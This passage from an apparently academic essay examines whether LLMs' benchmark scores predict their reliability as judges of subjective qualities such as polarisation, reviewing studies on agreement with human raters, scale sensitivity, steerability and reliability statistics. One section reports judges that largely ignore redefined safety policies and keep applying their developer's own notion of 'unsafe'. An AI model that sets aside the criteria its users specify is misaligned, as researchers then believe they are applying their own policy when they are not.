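The correlation between u and v can be anything from −1 to 1, so the correlation between benchmark results and judging can be anything from 0 to 0.96. It is 0.48 if u and v are unrelated, and lower if the things that help a model in exams, beyond general ability, tend to make it a worse judge. For example, training a model to find the one correct answer might make it worse at anticipating readers who disagree.

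A defender can point out that 0.8 is too low, because if one component accounts for 79.4% of the variation, a typical benchmark's correlation with it is about √0.794, or 0.89. The correlation between the benchmark and judging ability would then lie between 0.17 and 0.90, so it would have to be positive. But the 0.6 is invented, and only experiments that measure how well models judge can replace it. Even with a perfect correlation, the benchmark would only rank the models correctly, and the top-ranked model could still be a bad judge.

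There is also direct evidence that doing a task well and judging it well can come apart. Among people, someone who can write a good short story can almost always answer simple questions about it. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that this doesn't hold for AI models. They wrote the hypothesis as

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where g is how well someone produces answers for a task t, u is how well they understand such answers, and ε is a reasonably large gap. If a person and a model write equally well, the person should understand the writing noticeably better.

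The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, asking each model first to produce an answer and then to pick the right one from a list. In 10 of the 13, at least one of the models was better than people at producing answers and worse at picking them. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the other options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. In a second test, models often gave wrong answers to questions about their own texts. The researchers assumed that people would answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but did not measure this. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to judges and described a case in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then marked the same answer as wrong.

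Those models are now obsolete, but Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found a similar gap in much newer ones. They took problems mainly from MATH, one of the four benchmarks cited for Gemini, and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. They damaged the reasoning in the correct solutions but kept the right answer. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The damaged solution says that the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" requires 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote.

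All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. Their accuracy at grading the damaged solutions ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. Their problem-solving scores were too similar to distinguish the good graders from the bad ones.

Being able to find the answer seems to have contributed to the models' mistakes. In four openly available models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal signals for the right answer with those for a wrong one, and this reversed more than half of the mistaken verdicts. The models had apparently been checking the answer instead of the reasoning. This error may not affect judgments of polarisation, which have no correct answer for the judge to find first.

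Some evidence supports using benchmark results to validate a judge. Newer models graded much better than older ones, and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.4%, above the 74.5% that people scored on a set of easier problems. MMLU-Pro and most of MMMU ask models to choose between answers, so they test something closer to judging than MATH does. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), models were reliably better at verifying facts than at generating them at some stages of learning, though not all. The relationship between doing and judging therefore depends on the task, so a researcher would have to examine it separately for polarisation.

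### What the benchmarks leave out

Even a very capable judge can give misleading scores. Some of its errors may be random and others constant, like those of the two bathroom scales. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that errors can also follow a pattern: on dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. A simple model of an AI judge can include all three kinds of error:

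score = a + b × quality + c × surface features + noise

The constant a measures how generous or harsh the judge is in general. The number b measures how strongly its scores respond to the quality itself, and c measures how strongly they respond to things like dramatic wording. Noise is random variation in the scores. An ideal judge would have a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.

Suppose readers give a calm but one-sided article about housing, with no dramatic phrases, a 7 for polarisation, and an excited report on a football final, with three dramatic phrases, a 3. Judge A has a = 1, b = 0.8 and c = 0, so without noise it scores the housing article 6.6 and the football report 3.4. Judge B has a = 3, b = 0.2 and c = 1, so it scores them 4.4 and 6.6, which reverses the order. Both judges could still choose the same letter on every question in MMLU-Pro, because none of the questions is about how polarising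 a text is, so no answer depends on a, b or c. Benchmark results can suggest that b is close to zero for a very weak model, because it can't follow the article, but they can't show that b is high for a strong model.

Estimating these numbers requires scores to compare with the judge's. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against lists of ten points, with the correct verdicts known in advance. The model's totals had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct ones, but it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were there. If these rates apply equally to all answers, an answer that makes g of the ten points gets an average score of

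0.999g + 0.104(10 − g) ≈ 1.04 + 0.9g

so a is about 1 and b is about 0.9. An answer with five and a half points should then get nearly half a point too many, which fits the average excess of 0.46 that Zhu measured. Nobody could have worked this out from the model's results on other tests.

The c term may be larger for subjective qualities, where no checklist limits what the judge pays attention to. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that programs that saw only the surface form of texts could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often by relying on surface form.

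The equation also assumes that the judge is measuring the right quality. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a case where it wasn't. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and one of them had the wrong destination in its instructions. When the agents could read each other's messages, the rate of false statements that an AI judge found rose from 0.289 to 0.554, and Rodrigues concluded that the error was spreading. But the judge had also counted agents that mentioned the wrong destination to point out the mistake. Three AI judges from different companies then relabelled the messages. The increase disappeared when Rodrigues counted only the false statements that agents made as their own, and most of it returned when he counted every mention. People haven't checked these labels yet, but the example shows why a better model wouldn't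 necessarily have helped, since the mistake was in the original judge's instructions, which it had followed.

Asking for a "polarisation" score without defining the term makes this mistake even more likely. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion even when the prompt defines it. When people dispute a word's meaning, Jacobs and Wallach recommend stating which meaning a measurement uses, because a single score is unlikely to capture every meaning.

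How much each error matters depends on what someone does with the scores, which is why Kane separated the interpretation of a score from its use. The constant a matters to an editor with a fixed limit, but it drops out when someone compares two versions of the same article by subtracting one score from the other:

difference in scores = b × change in quality + c × change in surface features + noise

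This makes c especially important for Cheng and colleagues' study, because rewriting articles to be more engaging changes their surface features a lot. If a phrase like "startling revelation" raises Gemini's polarisation score by itself, the rewrites will score as more polarising even if readers don't find them so.

The defender's last reply is that nobody can fully validate a measure before using it, and that a model with strong benchmark results is a sensible place to start. Jacobs and Wallach would accept part of this, since they treat validity as a matter of degree. But the evidence they ask for includes whether the scores look plausible, match established measures of the same thing, and predict what they should. Benchmark results don't provide this evidence, because all of it comes from examining the judge's scores for polarisation.

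## Do models with better benchmark results make better judges?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested, or came close to testing, whether benchmark results correlate with judging ability across a range of models. They show that stronger models are usually better judges, largely because very weak models are bad ones. The correlation is much weaker among the leading models that a researcher would choose between, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with a checkable answer.

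### Tasks with a checkable answer

It is easy to check whether a judge was right when the questions have an answer key. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini answer expert-level science questions and competition mathematics problems, then had 17 models score the answers. They measured each judge by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.4 came first with 0.934, and the small Llama-3.1-8B came last with 0.696. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google built for speed and low cost, still reached 0.900, so most of the difference between judges was below that score.

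*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz et al., 2025) compared 54 judges on a simpler task. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and decided whether the chatbot's answer matched the reference fully, partly or not at all. Three trained annotators did the same for all 1,994 answers. The judges' correlations with the annotators' average rating ran from 0.02 for the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to 0.880 for Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024. GPT-4.5, which was newer and far more expensive, scored 0.874. GPT-5-chat came 33rd with 0.809, barely ahead of the small Llama-3.1-8B with 0.800. By Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, Llama-3.1-8B was slightly ahead of GPT-5-chat, at 0.730 to 0.720.

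Han and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size, but they didn't vary the training to test this. A simpler explanation is that comparing two short answers takes little ability, so ability beyond that adds little. GPT-5-chat may also have sometimes been right when the annotators were wrong. Judges were scored against human opinion, and the annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80, so a judge that caught errors they had missed would have scored lower.

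In both studies, readers have to infer the judges' general ability from the models' names and sizes. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured answering and judging on the same questions. Eleven judges answered questions from 21 sets, including all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, and then marked three weaker models' answers to those questions as correct or incorrect. In the three collections the paper reports in detail, judges that answered more questions correctly also tended to mark answers more accurately.

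The researchers then looked inside each judge. If a model can answer a particular question, does it mark other answers to that question more accurately? A plain correlation would be misleading here, because most models get the easy questions right, and the judges tended to mark too many answers as correct. A judge that accepts nearly everything will look accurate on easy questions whether or not it knows the answers. The researchers therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the effect of a third variable:

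r(G, J | A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) · r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²)(1 − r(J, A)²)]

The partial correlations are based on whether the judge answered the question correctly, whether it marked the other model's answer correctly, and whether that answer was right. Of the 33 partial correlations, 25 were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5.

Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the top model on a benchmark may not be a reliable judge is probably true, but these correlations don't show it. Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and marks 90 answers correctly, while model B answers 60 and marks 60 correctly. If each model's marking errors are scattered at random over the questions, the partial correlation is zero for both, yet A is the better judge. Someone choosing a judge needs to compare models, and in this study that comparison supported using benchmark results to infer judging ability.

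That comparison has its own weakness, because it measures marking skill with F1, which can give high scores to judges that accept too many answers. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that the judge accepted. If 90% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts them all without reading them gets an F1 of 0.95.

The researchers also strengthened the link within each judge by showing it its own answer as a reference, which raised the partial correlations by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, this improved the marking only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions correctly themselves. For the Harbour Street paragraph, a judge has only its own opinion to compare with, not an answer.

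### Judging which answer people prefer

Preferences between chatbot replies are closer to a subjective quality, because people may prefer one of two correct replies. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models in two ways. For the first, each model answered a set of user requests, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of an older GPT-4. For the second, each model judged such pairs of answers itself, and the researchers measured how closely it agreed with GPT-4o.

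Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. Between the 15 models' rankings at writing and at judging, it was 0.84 on AlpacaEval (805 requests, often open-ended), 0.94 on WildBench (mixed requests, 14% of them for creative writing) and 0.97 on Arena-Hard (500 harder, more technical requests). These results are compatible with the "generative AI paradox", in which a model writes better than it judges, because all 15 models could be worse at judging than at writing and still rank in the same order on both.

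These correlations are so high partly because the researchers left out many pairs. GPT-4o judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and they dropped each pair on which its two verdicts disagreed. This removed 58% of the pairs in AlpacaEval and 51% in Arena-Hard. With all the pairs included, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79. The filter makes sense if the aim is to find pairs with a reliable verdict, but it probably removes the close calls, and most comparisons of a quality like engagement may be close.

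The correlation also depends on which model is used as the standard. The researchers used GPT-4o's verdicts to rank the models both as writers and as judges. A model with preferences similar to GPT-4o's will write answers that GPT-4o rates highly and give verdicts that match GPT-4o's, so the two rankings could match to some extent even if people disagreed with both. When the researchers used each of the 15 models in turn as the standard, the correlation was generally much lower, especially with small models such as Llama-3-8B, though with Llama-3-70B on Arena-Hard it was still about 0.9. The researchers suggest that the lower correlations arise because weak models give noisier verdicts. This is plausible, since random verdicts would produce a correlation of about zero.

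Liu and colleagues also compared models' judgments with human preferences, without relying on GPT-4o's. They had 23 models judge 4,188 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, where human annotators had clearly preferred one answer in each pair. The models' ranking by agreement with these annotators correlated at 0.81 with their ranking on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on the models' own answers. Models whose answers people preferred therefore tended to agree more with human preferences when judging.

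The paper's table of scores also allows a direct test of the benchmark inference, although the paper doesn't report one. The table includes scores on MixEval, a test made of questions from older benchmarks that resemble real user queries, with answers graded against known ones. Across the 23 models, the correlation between MixEval scores and agreement with the HelpSteer3 annotators is 0.88. This is strong evidence for the benchmark inference, at least for clear preferences and across a wide range of models. The weakest model, Gemma-2-2B, scored 26.2 on MixEval and 16.1 on agreement, while Llama-3.1-405B scored 66.0 and 73.1.

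The same table includes two of the models that Cheng and colleagues used on the news articles. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini have almost identical MixEval scores, 47.4 and 47.6, but their scores for agreement with people are 60.2 and 66.1. By this measure, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Cheng and colleagues chose as a judge for its benchmark results, agreed with people less than GPT-4o mini, which they had ruled out. They had other reasons for ruling it out.

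*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs from the same collection. Among general-purpose models, agreement with people rose from 69% of pairs for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This study, too, removed awkward cases. The researchers edited most of the pairs to test for biases, and kept an edited pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human preference. On one set of 500 pairs that were not checked this way, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with people on 57% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 74%.

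Their results also show that a judge can improve without becoming more capable in general. Developers train reward models on human preferences to give a text a single score. Seven reward models with about eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size) agreed with people on 79% to 83% of the pairs they judged. One of them, a version of Qwen3-8B, reached 80%, compared with about 74% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B on the same pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still did better, at about 87%. Special training doesn't always help, though. JudgeLM-7B, which its developers trained to write out judgments, agreed with people on only 53% of the full set, barely better than guessing.

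### Larger and newer judges

Comparing different sizes of one model family removes some of the differences between companies' training methods. It also matches a decision researchers often face, whether to pay for the larger version. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2 on four sets of judgments. LLMBar contains pairs designed to mislead a judge, PandaLM and a sample from Chatbot Arena contain human preferences, and the fourth set is part of the data from Han and colleagues.

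The table combines their results with the model sizes the other studies tested. "B" stands for billions of parameters. The measures differ between studies, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Judges | Task | Study | Results, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B | Scoring exam answers | Kim and colleagues | 0.696, 0.888 |
| Gemma 3: 4B, 12B, 27B | Scoring exam answers | Kim and colleagues | 0.875, 0.879, 0.879 |
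| Qwen3: 8B, 14B, 32B | Scoring exam answers | Kim and colleagues | 0.841, 0.848, 0.841 |
| Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B, 405B | Comparing with a reference | Han and colleagues | 0.800, 0.868, 0.862 |
| Gemma 3: 1B, 12B, 27B | Comparing with a reference | Han and colleagues | 0.614, 0.772, 0.879 |
| Qwen3: 1.7B, 32B | Comparing with a reference | Yang and colleagues | 0.595, 0.530 |
| Qwen3: 1.7B, 32B | Misleading pairs (LLMBar) | Yang and colleagues | 0.463, 0.678 |
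| Qwen3: 1.7B, 32B | Human preferences (Chatbot Arena) | Yang and colleagues | 0.625, 0.688 |
| Qwen3: 1.7B, 32B | Human preferences (PandaLM) | Yang and colleagues | 0.779, 0.769 |

Larger judges usually do better, but the gain depends on the task as much as on the model. Increasing Gemma 3's size from 12 to 27 billion parameters made no difference when it scored exam answers but a large difference when it compared answers with a reference. The larger of two Qwen3 models, nearly nineteen times the size of the smaller, matched human preferences about six percentage points more often on Chatbot Arena but no more often on PandaLM.

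Yang and colleagues ran 18 statistical tests of single upgrades, from one size or release to the next. After a correction for the number of tests, only two gains remained statistically significant, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. Later upgrades may still help, because several small gains can add up, and a set the size of LLMBar (419 pairs) is too small to detect a gain of one or two points. But these results give little support for assuming that the next release will be a noticeably better judge. No judge led on all four sets, and judges' rankings often change from one test of judging to another.

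### What a correlation of 0.65 is worth

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) studied how well models judge whether a request to a chatbot is safe. This question has no universal answer, since asking about alcohol, for example, may be acceptable in one country and not in another. They had 13 models label requests as safe or unsafe under a written policy and compared the labels with those of professional annotators. For the ten general-purpose models, they then checked whether results on other tests predicted how well each one judged.

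Scores on knowledge tests correlated most strongly with judging. For MMLU and a multilingual version of it, the average correlation was 0.62 on 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and 0.68 on 194 English requests full of recent slang and events. But Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, had the best score on the Korean knowledge test and was the worst judge of the Korean requests. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, had no significant correlation with judging on either of these datasets or on Sorry-Bench, a public collection. GPT-OSS-20B gave very safe answers itself but was poor at judging the safety of the English requests.

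The researchers' conclusion that general ability doesn't indicate judging ability is a little too strong. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.91, so the study doesn't rule out that knowledge predicts judging very well. The sample is also too small for the IFEval result to show that following instructions is irrelevant.

Suppose, though, that the true correlation is 0.65. Squaring it gives 0.42, so benchmark results would account for 42% of the variation in judging and leave 58% to other things. If someone predicts each model's judging from its benchmark score, the typical error is √(1 − 0.65²) = 0.76 times as large as it would be without the score, which is a reduction of only 24%. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that the model with the better benchmark score is also the better judge is

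½ + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.65, the model with the higher benchmark score is the better judge in 73% of pairs. That is clearly better than chance, but choosing by benchmark score would still give the worse judge more than a quarter of the time.

Even this overstates how much benchmarks help in choosing among leading models, because of an effect that statisticians call restriction of range. Height helps explain why some people in a town can play professional basketball and others can't. Within a professional team, where everyone is tall, height is a much weaker predictor of who plays best. It still matters as much, but the players differ less in height, so their other differences explain more of the variation in how well they play.

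The effect is easy to calculate. Put benchmark results (B) and judging (J) on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and write

J = rB + √(1 − r²) · e

where e is everything else that affects judging. Now suppose that a researcher considers only models whose benchmark results are k times as spread out as before, with k less than 1. The first part of J shrinks to k times its former spread, and the second part stays the same. The new correlation is

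r′ = rk / √(r²k² + 1 − r²)

| Spread of benchmark results | Correlation with judging | Variation accounted for | Chance that the higher scorer is the better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.65 | 42% | 73% |
| Half as wide | 0.39 | 15% | 63% |
| A quarter as wide | 0.21 | 4% | 57% |

The scores from Liu and colleagues show the effect in real data. Across all 23 models, the correlation between MixEval scores and agreement with the human annotators is 0.88. Among the eleven models with the best MixEval scores, it falls to 0.47. Llama-3-70B scores higher than Qwen-2.5-72B on MixEval (57.0 to 52.6) but much lower as a judge (58.8 to 70.7). The eleven models' MixEval scores are about half as spread out as the full set's, which by the formula would lower the correlation only to 0.68. The further drop may be chance, since eleven models are very few, or judging may level off once a model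 is good enough, as it seems to in the comparison with reference answers.

Today's leading models score even closer together on the older benchmarks, where most are near the maximum, so a small lead on one of those tests is very weak evidence that a model is the better judge.

### When the user's definition differs from the model's

A judge can agree well with people and still ignore what its user asked for. If the user's definition of a quality matches the one the model learned in training, nobody will notice. Alloula and colleagues looked for this by changing the definition of "unsafe" in the prompt. They called a judge steerable if its labels changed accordingly, and measured this as the share of labels that differed between two definitions, s and s′:

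Steerability = (1/N) · (number of texts for which the label under s′ differs from the label under s)

First, the researchers removed the definition. The judges' accuracy changed by no more than about 0.02, so they had hardly needed it. Next, the researchers tried two new policies. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other was stricter and treated even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe, so a judge should mark "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their labels to follow the new policies, but they changed about 5%.

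The judges could follow unusual definitions. When the researchers declared that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, most judges labelled more than 95% of a set of sports texts correctly. Removing any mention of safety from the prompt also helped. When asked to sort the same requests into "category 1" and "category 2" under the same altered policies, the judges changed their labels more than twice as often. With the first altered policy, this raised their accuracy on the multilingual requests from 57.5% to 68.1%. But renaming the categories didn't always help. When the judges assessed chatbots' replies along with the requests, it lowered their accuracy under the stricter policy from 68.4% to 49.4%.

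More capable judges weren't reliably more steerable. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least, and steerability had no significant correlation with accuracy under the ordinary policy. Under the sports rule, the Claude models kept calling some truly dangerous requests unsafe although they had nothing to do with sport. This may be desirable in a chatbot, since a user shouldn't be able to redefine danger with a sentence, but researchers who use such a model as a judge may believe they are applying their own policy when they are mostly applying the developer's.

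This may also explain why GPT's polarisation ratings stayed much the same when Cheng and colleagues added the human raters' definition to the prompt. The model may have made little use of the definition. But developers train models heavily on safety and probably less on what counts as polarising, so a judge may be easier to steer on polarisation than on safety. Researchers could test this by giving the judge a definition of polarisation that ought to change its scores.

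When a judge fails because it doesn't know a word, explaining the word in the prompt may help as much as switching to a more knowledgeable model. The English requests contained expressions newer than most of the models' training data. When Alloula and colleagues added short explanations of these expressions, the judges' F1 scores rose by 0.06 on average, and Llama 70B became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

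### How little of the evidence is about subjective qualities

None of these studies had models rate how engaging or polarising a text is. The closest task was choosing between two chatbot replies, but those preferences reflect both taste and correctness. A person may prefer one reply for its tone or because the other gets a date wrong. A more knowledgeable model is better at spotting the wrong date, so benchmark results can predict agreement with people even if those results are unrelated to judging tone. Such errors may explain much of the 0.88 correlation between MixEval and human preferences, especially because Liu and colleagues used only pairs with a clear winner.

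If that is right, the relationship should weaken as tasks become harder to check. Some results fit this. Liu and colleagues found a lower correlation between writing and judging for AlpacaEval's more open-ended requests than for Arena-Hard's technical ones. Yang and colleagues found that the largest Qwen3 scored 21.5 percentage points higher than the smallest on LLMBar's misleading pairs, but only 6.3 points higher on one set of human preferences and 1.0 point lower on another. The high correlation on WildBench, which includes creative-writing requests, is evidence against the prediction, although GPT-4o was again the standard. Human preferences are also noisier than an answer key, which limits how much any judge's score on them can improve.

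Judges also behave less predictably on tasks without an answer key. Lin and colleagues found that judges overestimated the share of correct answers by 1 to 7 percentage points on grade-school mathematics, by 11 to 22 on MMLU-Pro and by 23 to 36 on creative writing, where human preferences were the standard. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales, including 0 to 5, 0 to 1,000 and 0.74 to 1.48, and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Scores differed from those on the ordinary five-point scale by more than 10 points in 12% of cases for mathematics, science and code, and in 20% for tasks that needed more judgment, such as assessing writing.

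Stronger models' scores changed less when the rating scale changed. When Kim and colleagues switched from a five-point scale to one from 0.74 to 1.48, 13% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99% of Llama-3.1-8B's. But they made this comparison only on science and mathematics questions, because those have an answer key. An equivalent study of a subjective quality would need to have readers and a range of leading models rate the same texts, then compare each model's agreement with the readers to its benchmark results.

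## What does agreement with human raters show when the raters disagree?

A researcher who compares a judge's ratings with readers' ratings has to summarize their agreement in a single number, and the choice of statistic can change which judge looks best. The researcher also has to decide what counts as the right score when readers disagree.

### What each statistic rewards

Suppose a person and a judge each read 100 articles and call each one "polarising" or "not polarising".

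| | Person: polarising | Person: not |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: polarising** | 80 | 8 |
| **Judge: not** | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 articles, so percent agreement is 85%. This figure is easy to understand, but it tends to be high when one label is much more common than the other. A judge that called every article polarising without reading any would agree with the person on 87 articles.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

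κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the agreement observed, and pₑ is the agreement the two would reach by luck if each handed out labels at random but used each label as often as before. The judge called 88 articles polarising and the person 87, so

pₑ = (0.88 × 0.87) + (0.12 × 0.13) = 0.781

κ = (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = 0.31

The judge's kappa is 0.31, which means its agreement with the person is 31% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This reflects a real weakness, because the judge recognised only 5 of the 13 articles that the person called not polarising. A judge that always says "polarising" would get a kappa of 0.

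Kappas from different collections of texts are hard to compare, because kappa depends on how common each label is. Suppose a judge correctly labels 92% of polarising articles and 92% of the others. Its kappa is 0.84 if half the articles are polarising but 0.70 if 87% are, even though it makes mistakes at the same rate.

Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious, so on a ten-point scale a 6 against a 7 counts the same as a 1 against a 10. Correlations and Krippendorff's alpha take the size of a disagreement into account in different ways. Spearman's correlation, unlike Pearson's, ignores spacing. Alpha is

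α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. For scores, a common measure of disagreement is the squared difference. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings.

Suppose a person gives five articles 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and three judges score the same articles in the same order:

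| Judge's scores | Exact matches | Pearson | Spearman | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 0% | 0.89 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.70 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The first judge always scores two points too high, but correlations don't detect a constant error. The judge in the last row does well on exact matches and kappa, yet it gave the most polarising article the lowest score, so an editor who wants to catch polarising articles should avoid it. The first judge ranks highest by Pearson's correlation, the second by alpha and the third by kappa, so researchers should report more than one statistic and state what the scores are for.

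### Twenty-one judges and three collections

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three collections of paired answers and gathered about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench contains the chatbot answers and human preferences from Zheng and colleagues' study. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench contains 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

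On MT-Bench, the judges chose the same answer as the human raters 79% to 85% of the time. Their kappas, which correct for agreement expected by chance, were only 0.38 to 0.51, and every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell better answers from worse ones.

Chance agreement probably explains only part of this gap. MT-Bench has three labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. If all three were equally common, judges and people would agree by chance a third of the time, and 85% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the percentages leave out pairs that people called ties and the kappas apparently include them. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' study,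 which by the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.49, close to what Norman and colleagues found. The judges may be good at picking the better answer when there is one but poor at recognising ties.

A kappa of 0.49 also isn't low compared with agreement between humans. The human raters in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed with one another 63% of the time with ties counted. That gives a kappa of about 0.45, which is near the middle of the range for the 21 judges.

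On RewardBench, kappa was on average only about 10 points below raw agreement, mainly because the judges made few mistakes. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so κ = 2pₒ − 1, and the gap between raw agreement (pₒ) and kappa equals the judge's error rate. At a given error rate, uneven labels widen the gap because they make chance agreement more common, so Norman and colleagues get the effect backwards when they attribute the larger gap on MT-Bench to its balanced labels.

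The judges' ranking also changed between collections. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. That is a fall of 15 places in the paper's table of ranks, although the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Some of the changes in rank are probably noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differed in kappa by less than 0.01 on average. Llama's fall is too large to be noise, since its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

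The most relevant result for the benchmark inference comes from comparing three generations of OpenAI models:

| Judge | Kappa on JudgeBench (correctness) | Kappa on MT-Bench (preference) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.309 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.606 | 0.457 |

Over almost two years of progress, kappa nearly doubled on tasks with one correct answer but hardly changed on tasks where the standard was human preference. Norman and colleagues had turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, so these results may understate its ability. The pattern could mean that general ability helps a judge find correct answers but does little to help it predict what people like. It could also mean that all three judges are close to a ceiling, because no judge can agree with every rater when the raters contradict one another. More agreement figures of the same kind can't distinguish between these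 explanations.

A judge's agreement with itself is much weaker evidence than its agreement with people. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time it saw the same pairs, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it also favoured one position in the prompt, choosing the answer there about 69% of the time even though every pair appeared in both orders. Because a judge can be consistent and still wrong, Norman and colleagues' validation protocol checks for both inconsistency and position bias.

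### What classical test theory can get wrong about judges

Psychologists developed classical test theory to work out how far they could trust exam scores. It treats each score as a true value plus an error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences:

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Researchers can estimate a judge's reliability on subjective qualities from its scores alone, without human ratings, but the result depends on the texts as much as on the judge. GPT-4o mini's scores for the *Times* articles had a standard deviation of 2.37 for polarisation and 0.82 for engagement. Suppose its random errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. Its reliability would then be 1 − 0.5²/2.37² = 0.96 for polarisation and 1 − 0.5²/0.82² = 0.63 for engagement. The judge would be equally precise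 on both, and its reliability would be lower for engagement only because those scores vary less.

Zhu demonstrated the problem with Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the 180 science answers and their ten-point checklists. One common statistic, KR-20, measures whether the points on a checklist tend to occur together:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²]

K is the number of points, pⱼ is the share of answers that get point j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the points occur independently, s² equals the sum above it and KR-20 is zero. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have looked just as unreliable. Zhu had given each answer a random selection of points, so the presence of one point did little to predict the others.

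The two values were so close partly by coincidence. If the judge had made its mistakes independently, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47, but its mistakes clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised the figure. In simulations with the judge's actual error rate of 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 only by making the answers differ more in quality.

Statistics for pass-or-fail decisions had a similar problem. With a pass mark of five points, the judge made the correct decision for 92.8% of the answers. Yet even error-free verdicts scored 0.54 on one standard index, Φ(λ), and 0.78 on another, Livingston–Lewis accuracy. Both indices treat the choice of checklist points as a source of error. That makes sense for an exam whose questions are sampled from a larger subject, but not for checking whether the judge applied this particular checklist correctly.

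Zhu's remedy is to calculate each statistic for the correct labels too, and to report how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. This works for science answers, but for a subjective quality the nearest thing to correct labels is a set of human ratings, and raters often disagree.

### Why raters disagree

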